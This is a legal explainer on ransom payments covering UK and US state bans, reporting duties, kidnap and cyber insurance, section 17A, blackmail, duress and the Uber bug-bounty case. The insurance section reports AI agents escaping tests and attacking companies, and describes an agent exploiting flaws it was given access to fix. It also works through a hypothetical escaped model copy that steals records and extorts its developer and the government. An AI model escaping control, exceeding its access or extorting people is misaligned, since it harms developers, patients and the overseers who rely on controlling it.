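The UK government's *Government Security Policy* already tells departments, and other bodies funded solely by central government, not to use that money to pay ransoms. Only an "exceptional ministerial direction" can override this. The policy covers ransom demands whether or not they involve ransomware, so it already extends to data-only extortion.

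But the policy does not apply to public bodies with enough funding from elsewhere, which would include many councils. If there is no link to terrorism, the government says it will try to persuade such a body not to pay but cannot stop it. The new ban would make that advice a legal prohibition and extend it to private companies that run critical infrastructure.

The existing policy also reflects an international pledge by the Counter Ransomware Initiative, a group of governments that the US first convened in 2021. In a 2023 joint statement, its members agreed that "relevant institutions under the authority of our national government" should not pay ransomware demands. The pledge is a political commitment without penalties. It doesn't cover private companies and arguably leaves out local authorities, so a government can honour it in full while most ransomware victims in its country remain free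 to pay.

### North Carolina and Florida

Two American states already forbid public bodies from paying ransoms. The Cabinet Office calls the British ban the first of its kind, which is true only if it means the first national ban, as TechRound describes it.

North Carolina's 2021 law applies to state agencies, including the state university, and to local bodies such as cities, counties, school districts and community colleges. None of them may "submit payment or otherwise communicate with" an attacker who has encrypted their data and offered to decrypt it for a ransom. They must consult the state's Department of Information Technology instead.

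The ban on communicating is unusually strict. Victims often talk to hackers without intending to pay, to gain time or find out what was stolen. The owners of the *Longchamp* saved millions by haggling, but a county in North Carolina may not even start a conversation. However, the law applies only where the attacker has encrypted data, so on its wording a county could pay a gang that had only stolen files and threatened to publish them.

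Florida's law, which took effect in July 2022, closes that gap by covering demands made "to prevent the publication of the data" as well as demands for restoring access. State agencies, counties and municipalities may not "pay or otherwise comply with" a ransom demand, so a Florida city that dropped a lawsuit or changed a policy to satisfy a hacker would break the law even if it spent nothing.

Florida's list of public bodies is shorter than North Carolina's. It leaves out state universities and does not mention the special districts that run some of the state's public hospitals. Neither ban makes an exception for threats to life or sets a specific penalty for a public body that pays.

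### Duties to report

A reporting law lets victims decide whether to pay but requires a report to the government. The main reporting laws differ in who must report and in which event the deadline is counted from.

| | Who reports | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK plan | Medium and large businesses | 72 hours after discovering the attack, with a further report after 28 days | Announced December 2026 |
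| Florida | State agencies, counties and municipalities | 12 hours after discovering the attack | In force since July 2022 |
| Australia | Businesses with turnover above A$3 million, and some infrastructure operators | 72 hours after paying or learning that someone paid for them | In force since May 2025 |
| US federal law (CIRCIA) | Critical infrastructure organisations that meet the rule's criteria | 24 hours after paying, and 72 hours after reasonably believing that a serious incident has occurred | Not yet in force at the start of 2026 |

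Australia considered banning payments after hackers stole millions of health insurance records in 2022, but chose a reporting duty instead. The *Cyber Security Act 2024* requires a report only if the attackers receive money or another benefit. Businesses that refuse to pay don't have to report the attack under this duty, so the proportion of victims who pay can't be calculated from the reports. The British plan would produce better statistics because businesses would have to report an attack whether or not they paid. The Australian duty also exempts government bodies, which are the main target of the proposed British ban.

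A company that fails to report in Australia can face a civil penalty of about A$99,000, at the rates that applied when the duty began. With narrow exceptions, the Act bars prosecutors and regulators from using a report as evidence against the company that made it, though the police may still investigate a crime that the report reveals. This protection would help a firm like the manufacturer that was warned of a possible sanctions link. The British announcement did not include a comparable protection.

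The American law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, has been much slower to take effect. Congress left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the reporting duty does not start until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA published a draft in April 2024 that would cover an estimated 316,000 organisations, but it missed its October 2025 deadline and postponed the final rule to May 2026.

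Once the duty applies, CISA will be able to demand information from an organisation that fails to report, and subpoena it if it doesn't respond. If the organisation ignores the subpoena, the Justice Department can take it to court. The Act doesn't forbid payment, and reporting under it will not make a payment to a sanctioned gang lawful.

### Does the attacker have to be a person?

Legislators have described the attacker differently. Florida's definition applies only if "a person or entity" introduces the software and demands the ransom. North Carolina's refers to an "entity" that encrypts the data.

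Australia's Act is more precise. The demand must come from an "extorting entity", and the Act defines an entity as an individual, a company, a partnership, a trust or one of a few other kinds of body. The list does not include computer programs, but a person using one would count as an individual.

Under CIRCIA, a ransomware attack must involve the use or threat of malicious code, or another digital method, to disrupt a system or compromise data and so extort a payment. The definition does not specify who must be responsible. If software made a demand on nobody's behalf, an American operator covered by CIRCIA would probably have to report paying it once the rule was in force, but an Australian business might not have to.

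## Is kidnap-and-ransom insurance legal?

Kidnap-and-ransom insurance is legal in the UK and the US. Paying an ordinary criminal is usually lawful, as *Masefield* confirmed for pirates, and so is insuring against the cost. Insurers must still obey the sanctions and terrorist-financing rules that bind other payers. In the UK, section 17A of the Terrorism Act 2000 also makes it a crime for an insurer to reimburse a ransom paid in response to a terrorist demand.

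### How a policy works

The policyholder pays the ransom, and the insurer reimburses the policyholder afterwards. Open Briefing's *Kidnap, Ransom and Extortion and Crisis Solution*, a guide for charities that work in violent places, warns that an organisation must therefore have the money to pay. Insurers sometimes agree to provide funds earlier, but a policyholder shouldn't count on it. If kidnappers accept £80,000 for a mining company's engineer, the company has to find the cash, deliver it, and then satisfy the insurer that the payment was lawful and met the policy's terms.

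The policyholder must also keep the policy as secret as possible. Kidnappers who know that an insurer will refund the ransom have less reason to believe a family that says it can't pay. *Held to ransom* (Shortland, 2019) reports that companies do not tell even the insured employees about the policy, so an employee taken hostage can't reveal it.

For many customers, the most useful part of a policy is the specialist consultant the insurer sends when someone is kidnapped. Open Briefing says that in the UK these consultants, often called negotiators, only advise, while the policyholder makes the decisions and talks to the kidnappers. The insurance broker Marsh (2014) said that all policies of this type covered the consultant's fees without limit, along with costs such as medical care, legal advice and the hostage's salary. Some charities buy policies without ransom cover, because their donors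 forbid it, and still get the consultant.

### How insurers hold down ransoms

Anja Shortland, a political economist at King's College London, argues that insurance has kept ransoms low in ordinary criminal kidnappings, although it might be expected to encourage kidnapping by giving victims more money to pay with. In *Governing Kidnap for Ransom* (2016), she describes insurers as a private government for a market that states don't regulate.

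Insurers need to discourage quick, generous payments, which help one victim but harm later ones. A family that pays $1 million on the first day may get its relative home sooner, but local criminals learn that a hostage is worth $1 million. Later victims and their insurers bear most of the cost. Each insurer is still tempted to settle early, because long negotiations are expensive and ransoms vary so much that nobody could prove its consultant had overpaid.

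*Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* (2016), Shortland's summary of her research for Good Authority, reports that insurers write or reinsure all kidnap policies at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers do business. About 20 firms compete for customers, but they follow the same procedure for resolving a kidnapping and share information about past cases. Lloyd's can exclude a firm that breaks the rules, and outsiders lack the information needed to set prices.

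Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Kidnap Insurance* (2017) quotes the example of a Mexican company owner whose kidnappers demanded $1 million and threatened to mutilate him. A consultant knew that earlier cases in the area had settled for around $100,000. The man's brother offered $40,000, saying that the company was short of cash, and then raised the offer by smaller and smaller amounts. After 16 days, the man's wife pawned her rings to bring the total to $99,814, and the kidnappers accepted.

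The shrinking increases suggest to kidnappers that the money is running out. Consultants also advise families never to raise an offer in response to a threat of violence, because the kidnappers would then threaten again. The consultants aim for a ransom that barely covers the cost of holding the hostage, so that nobody else takes up kidnapping. Shortland reports that for many years pirates in the Niger Delta reliably released hostages within a week for about $10,000. The ransom need not be money. In Yemen, a charity facing a demand for $500,000 got an aid worker back after 36 days in exchange for a generator for a sheikh's village.

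About 98% of insured victims of criminal kidnappings come home safely, according to Shortland, though outsiders can't easily check this figure because insurers and victims keep the cases secret. She contrasts these cases with terrorist kidnappings, in which the law keeps insurers out and governments have paid ransoms of several million dollars. She attributes the difference to the absence of insurers, which is plausible because a government can hardly claim that it has run out of money. But terrorists may also want publicity or the release of prisoners, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

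### What section 17A forbids

Before 2015, the funding offences clearly covered a company that paid terrorists, but it was less clear that they covered its insurer. An insurer that refunded a ransom after it was paid gave money to the company and nothing more to the terrorists. The law firm Cooley, in *Insurance Contracts and Terrorism*, thought that section 17, on funding arrangements, might have covered refunds anyway. Parliament removed the doubt by adding section 17A, headed *Insurance against payments made in response to terrorist demands*.

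An insurer commits the offence only if it makes the payment under an insurance contract, or "purportedly under it". The explanatory notes to the *Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015*, which added the section, say that this includes reinsurance, so a firm at Lloyd's could commit the offence by reimbursing another insurer. The word "purportedly" seems to cover an insurer that pays because it wrongly believes the policy requires it to. Cooley found it less clear whether the section covers a goodwill payment that the insurer knows it doesn't owe.

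The payment must also relate to money or property that someone has handed over, or will hand over, in response to a demand made "wholly or partly for the purposes of terrorism", so an insurer can't avoid the offence by providing the money in advance. This part of the test concerns the purpose of the demand, whereas section 15(3) liability depends on where the money may go. In the earlier example of pirates who share their ransoms with an armed Islamist group, a payer with reason to suspect this could be guilty under section 15(3). The insurer could argue that section 17A doesn't apply, because the pirates made the demand to enrich themselves and not to help the group.

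Finally, the insurer or the person who authorised the payment must have known, or had reasonable cause to suspect, that the ransom was a response to such a demand. After the case of Sally Lane and John Letts, a court would almost certainly treat "reasonable cause to suspect" as an objective test. But on the wording of the section, the demand must also have been a terrorist one, so an insurer with good reason to suspect terrorists does not commit this offence if the kidnappers turn out to be ordinary criminals.

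If an insurer commits the offence with the consent or connivance of a director, manager or similar officer, or because of that person's neglect, the officer is also guilty. A chief executive who never set up checks could face prosecution over a payment he knew nothing about. A court can order the forfeiture of the amount the insurer paid, in addition to a prison sentence of up to 14 years.

Like the other funding offences, this one covers payments made abroad, and Cooley's description of the rule does not limit it to British insurers. However, the Home Office's *Counter-Terrorism and Security Bill Factsheet* did not suggest prosecuting foreign insurers. It relied on other countries to stop them, citing Security Council Resolution 2133. It also says that an insurer with reasonable cause to suspect terrorism must tell the National Crime Agency and seek its consent before paying.

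### Why the government acted, and why insurers objected

The government announced the new offence in November 2014, when ISIS was holding Western hostages. The Home Office estimated that the group had raised $35 million to $45 million from kidnapping in the previous year. It said there was "no suggestion" that British insurers had been reimbursing terrorist ransoms, but it was concerned that victims might be more willing to pay if they expected to be reimbursed, though it judged this risk to be small. In Hansard's *Counter-Terrorism and Security Bill* (2014), the minister James Brokenshire said that the offence would put the legal position "beyond any doubt".

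Some of the industry was content with the change. The insurer Hiscox welcomed it in *Terrorism legislation* (2014) because its policies already excluded illegal ransoms. Lloyd's said in *New UK Counter-Terrorism and Security Bill impacting insurers and reinsurers* (2014) that the law on refunds had been ambiguous, but it expected the change to have little practical effect.

HFW's *UK Counter-Terrorism and Security Bill* (2014) argued that the government had chosen the wrong target, because governments, not companies or families, were usually the ones paying ISIS. It also found the bill's phrase "partly for the purposes of terrorism" too vague and preferred the test insurers already knew from sections 15 to 18, but Parliament kept the word "partly".

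HFW also worried that insurers might no longer be able to cover a consultant's fees in a terrorist kidnapping, even if nobody paid a ransom. Marsh disagreed, and its reading fits the text better, because a policyholder pays those fees for advice, not in response to the demand. A consultant who helped arrange a terrorist ransom could still commit the separate offence in section 17.

Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, raised a more practical objection in *Kidnap for Ransom*. Terrorists were responsible for only about 2% of kidnappings worldwide, and insurance covered few of those. But insurers might stop offering cover wherever terrorists operated, or the business might leave London. The authorities would then lose the information they received when insurers asked whether officials objected to a payment.

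Neither side claimed that British insurers were knowingly funding terrorists, so the offence probably matters most when nobody is sure who the kidnappers are. In those cases an insurer has good reason to refuse a claim, because wrongly paying risks a criminal conviction, while wrongly refusing risks a lawsuit. A family that honestly believed it was paying bandits may then have to bear the whole cost.

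### Why ransomware insurance has worked less well

Cyber insurance is a much larger business than kidnap insurance. The global cyber market was worth nearly $15 billion last year, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, while Keatinge put premiums for kidnap insurance in the UK at £60 million to £160 million in 2014. A typical cyber policy covers ransom payments, lost business, legal costs, and the work of investigating an attack and restoring systems. Lost business is usually the largest part of a claim, so an insurer may save money by paying a ransom quickly.

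Shortland, Keatinge and Jamie MacColl compared kidnap and cyber insurance in RUSI's *Insurance as Crime Governance*, partly through a workshop with 25 specialists. They found that cyber insurers had not agreed on how to negotiate with hackers or what security to require from customers. Cyber insurers also had nothing like the Lloyd's system to stop competition from undermining ransom discipline. The specialists thought the crimes were too different for cyber insurers to simply copy kidnap insurers' methods.

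One difference is that hackers can find out how much their victim can pay. In King's College London's *From Somali Pirates to Ransomware* (2026), Shortland says that insurers paid hackers' small early demands without question to keep businesses running, and the demands grew. Hackers inside a company's network could read its accounts and ask for a percentage of its turnover. They might also find the insurance policy and see how much the insurer would cover. The Mexican kidnappers could not check in this way whether the family was really short of cash.

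### AA v Persons Unknown

A cyber insurer may pay the ransom itself instead of reimbursing its customer. In October 2019, a hacker encrypted the systems of a company insured by a firm known in court as AA. AA agreed, through a company that specialised in such incidents, to pay $950,000 in bitcoin for a decryption tool, and sent 109.25 bitcoins. It then traced 96 of them to an address linked to Bitfinex, a cryptocurrency exchange, and went to court to recover them.

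AA asked for a proprietary injunction, an order that would stop the defendants from disposing of the 96 bitcoins while AA argued that the coins belonged to it. This raised the question of whether bitcoin is property. Under a Victorian case, *Colonial Bank v Whinney*, personal property seemed to include only physical things and rights that a person can enforce by suing someone. A bitcoin is not a physical thing, and owning one doesn't give anybody a right to sue.

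In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2020), decided in the High Court in December 2019, Mr Justice Bryan held that the Victorian judges had not meant to exclude new kinds of property. Courts had already accepted milk quotas and carbon emissions allowances as property. Bitcoin also met the usual tests because it is definable, identifiable and transferable, and has some permanence. He granted the injunction and ordered the defendants to provide information about who they were. He heard the case in private, partly because publicity might have alerted the hackers and led them to move the money.

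The judge decided only that AA had a serious case to argue, not that it was entitled to the bitcoins. AA's position was unusually strong because it had bought the bitcoins with its own money. An insurer that refunds a customer would normally have to rely on the customer's right to recover the ransom. The case also shows why it is useful to trace a ransom to an exchange. AA didn't know who the hackers were, but it could name Bitfinex and serve it with an order.

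### The French 72-hour rule

French law allows insurance for ransomware payments, but the insurer can pay out only if the victim files a complaint with the police or prosecutors within 72 hours of learning of the breach. A law of 24 January 2023 added this rule to the insurance code as article L. 12-10-1, which took effect that April. As Touzain (2023) explains, the original bill applied only to insurance for ransoms. The final version applies to any loss from a cyberattack, so a company that refuses to pay a ransom but misses the deadline can't claim on its insurance for lost business.

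According to the French Treasury's *FAQ sur l'obligation de dépôt de plainte en cas de cyberattaque*, the 72 hours for filing a complaint run from when the victim notices the damage, even if the attack began months earlier. The complaint must be formal, so phoning the police is not enough. The rule covers businesses, public bodies and the self-employed, but not people attacked in their private lives. A French company attacked abroad can file its complaint there instead if the attack is also a crime in that country, but the deadline is never extended. An insurer can still pay for emergency help under the policy if the victim misses the deadline.

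Unlike the reporting duties in Britain and Australia, the French rule needs no fine, because victims file a complaint to get their insurance money. The rule gives uninsured companies no reason to report, and it can be harsh on insured ones whose staff spend the first three days trying to restore their systems. L'Agefi's *Le délai de déclaration d'une cyberattaque devient la clé de l'indemnisation* (2026) reports that corporate risk managers hoped to change the deadline through a cybersecurity bill then before parliament.

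### Would a policy cover a demand from an AI?

Whether a policy covers an attack by an AI depends on its wording, which insurers are still deciding. Reuters reports that several insurers, including MSIG, QBE and Beazley, were reviewing their cyber policies after AI agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped from tests and attacked companies without direct human instruction. Their questions include whether an AI meets the definition of an attacker.

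If a policy covers a ransom demanded by "any person", the insurer could argue that a computer program isn't a person, and the policyholder would reply that some person must have built or run it. This argument wouldn't arise if the policy covered any threat to publish stolen data, whoever or whatever made it. *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, suggests that insurers may need to separate the technology from the harm in this way. It also suggests that existing policies may already cover an AI's actions if they cause a familiar kind of event, such as a data breach.

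The policyholder's own AI is a harder case. Many cyber policies require a security event such as unauthorised access, which can include an employee stealing data. An AI system isn't an employee, and it may not need unauthorised access if the company has already given it access to the whole network. Reuters describes a company that lets an agent into its systems to fix security holes, but the agent exploits one of them and exposes sensitive data. That example involves no outside hacker, and perhaps no unauthorised access at the start.

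Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script*, a British legal comment on the attack on Hugging Face, also says that current policies were not written for fully autonomous systems. It says insurers are beginning to distinguish between AI that people supervise and AI that acts alone. A developer whose model has escaped could therefore have trouble getting cover when it needs it.

In variant 1 of the running case, the copy of the model offers information and makes no threat, so an extortion policy would probably not cover a payment for the information, however valuable it was.

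The developer's best claim would be in variant 2, where the copy has stolen customer records and threatens to publish them, because that is a familiar kind of extortion. The insurer might still ask whether the copy stole the records after it escaped or had permission to read them beforehand. The developer's own model may also have seen the insurance policy already, which would break the secrecy that kidnap insurers rely on.

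Variant 3 involves several policies. The hospitals might be able to claim for disruption to their booking systems under their own cyber insurance, but the copy has made its demand to the developer. Because the copy is also demanding that the government withdraw a law, a British insurer would have to consider section 17A before reimbursing any payment. Whether that section applies depends on the purpose of whoever made the demand, so an insurer might well refuse to reimburse the payment until someone had established whether a human was behind the demand.

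Exclusions could also affect the developer's decision whether to pay. The law firm Fenwick reports in *End of Silent AI* that in January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI. It removes cover for injury and property damage arising from such systems under general liability policies, but doesn't apply to cyber or kidnap policies. If the developer's liability policy contained this exclusion, the developer might have no cover for claims by injured patients. If its cyber policy covered ransoms, the developer would then have a financial reason to pay.

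It is unclear how common AI exclusions have become. Hopkins (2026) included "absolute" exclusions for AI risks in *AI and Policy Wordings*, an April 2026 talk to people who draft policies for the Lloyd's market. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) quotes Erin Kenneally as saying that insurers are removing AI cover faster than they are adding it. Her company sells evidence that insurers can use to price AI risks, so she has an interest in saying so. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, describes cyber insurers as doing the opposite and confirming that they cover AI.

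Even a policy that clearly covered an AI's demand would lack much of what makes kidnap insurance work. The consultant in Mexico knew the local price of a hostage from earlier cases, but insurers have little claims data on losses caused by AI. Kidnappers also have to pay to feed and guard their hostage for as long as they hold out, while a copy of an AI that holds stolen files might be able to wait for months at almost no cost.

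## What separates a lawful settlement from a ransom?

Most settlements start with a threat, as in the earlier example of the supplier who was ready to sue over an unpaid invoice. The pressure can be severe, because a lawsuit may ruin a small company even if the company wins. English and American courts distinguish lawful pressure from extortion by looking at whether the payee had a good reason to demand the money and whether the pressure used to get it was of an acceptable kind.

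The distinction between a settlement and a ransom helps determine whether the payee has committed a crime and whether the payer can undo the deal. It rarely determines whether the payer has committed a crime, since paying an ordinary extortionist is lawful anyway. But it may determine which other rules apply. For example, a British hospital subject to the planned ban on ransomware payments could still settle a patient's negligence claim.

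### Threats, offers and baselines

Philosophers have approached the problem by trying to separate threats from offers. Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion shaped most of the later debate. On his account, someone makes a threat by proposing to leave another person worse off than a baseline if they refuse, and an offer by proposing to leave them better off than that baseline if they accept. A robber who demands a wallet at gunpoint makes a threat, because without the robber the victim would keep both wallet and life. An employer who proposes a job makes an offer, because a person who turns it down is no worse off than before.

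This only works if everyone agrees on the baseline. Nozick used the normal or expected course of events, but "expected" can mean what people predict or what morality requires. In one of his examples, an owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip a beating if the slave does him a favour. The proposal is an offer compared with a typical day, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat another person. Nozick thought that when the two baselines differ, the right one is whichever the recipient would prefer, so the owner is making a threat.

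Harry Frankfurt objected that the usual course of events is too unstable to be a baseline. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout on the debate, gives the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", which is roughly how things would stand without the proposer's involvement. This is close to the test that separated a reward from a ransom in the case of the lost dog.

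Alan Wertheimer, who drew heavily on legal cases in his 1987 book on coercion, usually set the baseline by what the recipient is entitled to. A customer who owes a debt has no right not to be sued for it, so a creditor who threatens to sue isn't proposing to leave the customer below that baseline. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer also thought that several baselines could be useful, depending on what was at issue.

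The choice can reverse the result:

| Proposal | Baseline: what usually happens | Baseline: what the recipient is entitled to | Baseline: the proposer's absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier will accept £35,000 for a £50,000 debt, or sue | Offer | Offer | Threat |
| A gang that has collected protection money for ten years will burn down a shop unless the owner pays again | Offer | Threat | Threat |
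| A boat owner will rescue a drowning stranger for £10,000, or sail on | Threat | Depends on whether there is a duty to rescue | Offer |

What usually happens is a poor baseline for the law, because the gang's long record of arson doesn't turn its demand into a service. A baseline that leaves out the proposer is no better for disputes about debts, because it makes every lawsuit a threat. A baseline of what each party is entitled to gives sensible answers in both cases, and the law mostly follows it. Its weakness is that someone must decide who is entitled to what before calling anything a threat, so two companies that disagree about a debt will also disagree about whether one is coercing the other.

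David Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* adds the question of who created the danger. Zimmerman imagines a man who kidnaps a worker, abandons him on an island and then offers him a miserable job in a factory there, with starvation as the alternative. The owner of a second factory, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, makes the same offer. The worker's choice is equally bad each time, but Zimmerman thinks that the second owner merely exploits him while the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper prevents him from being in the situation he would prefer.

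Baseline theories focus on how a proposal changes the position of the person who receives it, so *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* calls them "coercee-focused". English criminal law instead tests for blackmail by the state of mind of the person making the demand.

### When a demand is blackmail

Under section 21 of the *Theft Act 1968*, it is a crime to make an "unwarranted demand with menaces" in order to gain something or cause someone a loss. The maximum sentence is 14 years. Courts have interpreted "menaces" widely to cover a threat of anything unpleasant enough to influence an ordinary person, so it could include a threat to sue.

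An ordinary claimant does not commit blackmail because the offence covers only "unwarranted" demands. A demand with menaces is unwarranted unless the person making it believes both that they have "reasonable grounds" for the demand and that the menaces are a "proper means" of reinforcing it. The version of the section now in force, headed *Blackmail*, keeps this test.

The test depends on the demander's actual beliefs, even if they are mistaken. A builder who wrongly but honestly thinks a customer owes him £8,000 and threatens to sue is not a blackmailer. If he threatens to burn the customer's house down, he is a blackmailer even if the customer does owe him the money, because he can't think arson is a proper way to collect a debt.

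In *R v Harvey* (1981), the defendants had paid about £20,000 for what they thought was cannabis, and received rubbish. They kidnapped the seller's wife and child and threatened to kill or maim them unless he returned the money. The defendants may well have felt entitled to a refund, but the Court of Appeal held that this didn't matter, because nobody can believe that an act is a proper means of enforcing a demand if they know it is a crime.

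Blackmail can also involve a threat to do something legal. A man who discovers his neighbour's affair is free to tell the neighbour's wife, and also to ask the neighbour for £5,000. But he commits blackmail if he asks for the money in return for keeping quiet, unless he has the two beliefs that the Act requires. The baseline of entitlement can't easily explain this, because the neighbour isn't entitled to the man's silence.

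vLex's *The Final Word On Lawful Act Duress?* quotes Lord Atkin in *Thorne v Motor Trade Association* (1937), who said that someone who demands money by threatening a lawful act has to justify "not the threat, but the demand". The trade association kept a blacklist of dealers who broke its price rules, and a dealer could avoid the list by paying a fine. The House of Lords held that the association could lawfully demand a reasonable sum because it had a genuine business interest in enforcing its prices. A man who discovers an affair and demands money for his silence has no comparable interest.

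Under section 21, the demand can be for any kind of act, but the demander must be seeking a "gain" or intending to cause a "loss", and another section limits both terms to money or other property. An activist who threatens to release embarrassing photographs unless a minister resigns may therefore not be committing the offence, if the activist wants only a change of policy and isn't trying to cost the minister a salary.

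### Undoing the bargain

Unlike the law of blackmail, which punishes the payee, duress in contract law protects the payer as a victim. As Esly (2021) explains in *When the Law Says it is Fine to be a Fool*, English law will set aside a contract if one party agreed to it because of illegitimate pressure and had no alternative. For about forty years, this has included economic pressure as well as threats of violence. The doctrine differs from duress as a defence to a criminal charge.

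A contract made under duress is valid until the victim challenges it, and a victim who waits too long loses the right to do so. In *The Atlantic Baron* (1979), a shipbuilder demanded an extra 10% on the agreed price of a tanker, and the buyer gave in because it needed the ship. The court found that this was economic duress, but the buyer couldn't recover the money because it had taken delivery and then said nothing for about eight months.

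Duress is harder to identify when the threat is to do something lawful. In the leading case, the travel agent Times Travel made nearly all its money from selling tickets to and from Pakistan. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2021) explains that Pakistan International Airlines was the only airline flying the route, and could end its contract with the agent at a month's notice. Travel agents began claiming that the airline owed them commission. In 2012 the airline gave notice, cut Times Travel's allocation from 300 tickets a fortnight to 60, and offered a new contract on condition that the agent gave up its claims. Times Travel signed because it would otherwise have gone out of business.

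The trial judge held that this was duress, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. In *Pakistan International Airline Corporation (Respondent) v Times Travel (UK) Ltd (Appellant)*, the UK Supreme Court considered whether a lawful threat could be duress when the airline genuinely believed it was entitled to what it demanded. In August 2021 all five judges ruled for the airline. They accepted that a lawful threat can sometimes be duress, but Travers Smith's *Lawful Act Economic Duress* notes that they identified only two sets of circumstances in which it had been.

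In one of these, somebody exploits their knowledge of a crime. In the classic example, *Williams v Bayley* (1866), a son had forged his father's signature on promissory notes. The bank made it clear to the father that his son might be transported for life, and the father mortgaged his property to cover the debt. The House of Lords cancelled the mortgage, although the bank had lost money and could lawfully have gone to the police.

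A settlement can also resemble a ransom when someone facing a claim uses illegitimate means to weaken the claimant, and then makes the claimant drop it. In *Borrelli v Ting* (2010), the liquidators of a collapsed Hong Kong company urgently needed creditors to approve a plan that would fund their investigation. Ting, the company's former chairman, blocked the plan using forgery and false evidence, and withdrew his opposition only when the liquidators agreed to abandon any claims against him. The agreement was a settlement in form, but Ting had created the liquidators' predicament to obtain it, and the Privy Council set it aside.

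Lord Burrows would have added a further category, in which a person who has deliberately made the other side more vulnerable demands something they don't believe they are owed. The other four judges refused to treat bad faith alone as enough, because commercial parties often ask for more than they are due and courts would struggle to police this. Times Travel would also have lost under Lord Burrows's approach, because the airline honestly believed it owed no commission.

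The decision makes commercial bargains more secure, but it is harsh on a small company that depends on a single supplier. 39 Essex Chambers' *Landmark Decision on the Scope of Economic Duress in English Contract Law* (2021) describes it as clarifying the elements of duress. Under English law, payers can therefore seldom undo a bargain they made because of a lawful threat, however little choice they had.

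### The American version

The American rules on duress appear in the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute. American courts often follow it, although it is not a statute. Under section 175, a victim can undo a contract if an improper threat induced them to agree and left them "no reasonable alternative". Wertheimer's theory has two similar tests: whether the proposal was wrongful and whether the victim had an acceptable choice.

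Section 176 lists the improper threats. Some are improper whatever the terms of the deal:

- a threat to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as trespass), or a threat that would itself be a crime or a tort if it succeeded in obtaining property
- a threat of criminal prosecution
- a threat to sue, if made in bad faith
- a threat that breaches the duty of good faith under an existing contract with the victim

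Other threats are improper only if the resulting exchange is unfair. These are threats to harm the victim without significantly benefiting the threatener, threats made much more effective by the threatener's earlier unfair dealing, and threats to use power in any other way "for illegitimate ends".

A threat to sue is therefore acceptable if the claimant makes it in good faith, even if the claim turns out to be wrong. A threat to prosecute is improper even if the person threatened is guilty. An employer who catches a cashier stealing $5,000 may demand repayment and threaten a lawsuit. If she instead gets him to promise repayment by threatening to have him prosecuted, he may be able to cancel that promise, though he would still owe her whatever he stole.

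The rules on unfair exchanges give American judges more freedom than English judges have after *Times Travel*. An American court might have asked whether the airline's new contract was fair, and whether the airline's earlier failure to pay commission had left the agent too weak to refuse it. But this freedom also lets American courts set aside more deals, so an American payee can be less sure that a settlement will last.

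### Uber and the hackers

A bug bounty is a standing offer to reward outsiders who find and report security holes. In 2016 Uber used its bug bounty programme to pay two hackers who had already stolen its data. A criminal trial followed, and the case is now the main American authority on whether the parties can turn a ransom into a reward by agreement.

Hackers broke into Uber's private account on GitHub, a site where developers store code, and found keys to the company's Amazon storage. They downloaded the names and licence numbers of about 600,000 drivers, as well as records on about 57 million users. On 14 November 2016 they emailed Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, and demanded a large payment to delete the data. At the time, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating a similar breach from 2014, and Sullivan had testified to it about Uber's security ten days earlier.

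Uber paid $100,000 in bitcoin that December. In return, the hackers signed a non-disclosure agreement that described their attack as research and falsely stated that they had taken no data. They first signed with false names, then signed again with their real names after Uber tracked them down. According to *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California), Sullivan told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out". Nobody told the FTC until 2017, when a new chief executive discovered what had happened, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach.

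The programme had a nominal limit of $10,000 and had never paid anything close to $100,000, according to court documents quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Figures from Sullivan's own lawyers imply an average of about $2,000 for each flaw fixed in its first 100 days. The size of the payment alone suggests that Uber was paying for more than information about a flaw.

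In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC and of misprision, which means concealing a known felony. He received three years' probation, a $50,000 fine and 200 hours of community service, according to the judgment reproduced in the *Appendix* (2026) to his later petition. Prosecutors did not charge him with paying the hackers.

Sullivan appealed, arguing in part that there was no felony to conceal because the agreement had authorised the hackers' access retroactively. McKeown (2025) rejected this argument in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan*, writing for a unanimous panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The federal hacking statute applies to anyone who "accesses" a computer "without authorization", so permission must exist at the moment of access. The hackers had none, and their crime "could not be laundered" through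 an agreement they signed later.

McKeown also considered what would happen if companies could authorise a hack retrospectively. Hackers could steal data and demand both a ransom and immunity. Companies could also withdraw permission retrospectively, which would make an honest researcher's past work a crime. Few people would then take part in bug bounties. The court left open whether a bounty programme can give researchers permission in advance.

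On misprision, Sullivan also argued that he had at least believed the agreement made the hack legal. The court replied that an agreement genuinely meant to do this would have described the incident accurately, and that Sullivan was still calling the hackers "unauthorized" a year later. Courthouse News reports that his lawyer told the judges nobody had ever been prosecuted after a bug bounty agreement. That may be true, but such agreements normally reward people who follow the programme's rules.

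Sullivan argued against the obstruction charge that he personally had no duty to tell the FTC anything. The court held that this did not matter, because Uber had such a duty and the jury must have found that he wilfully caused Uber to breach it.

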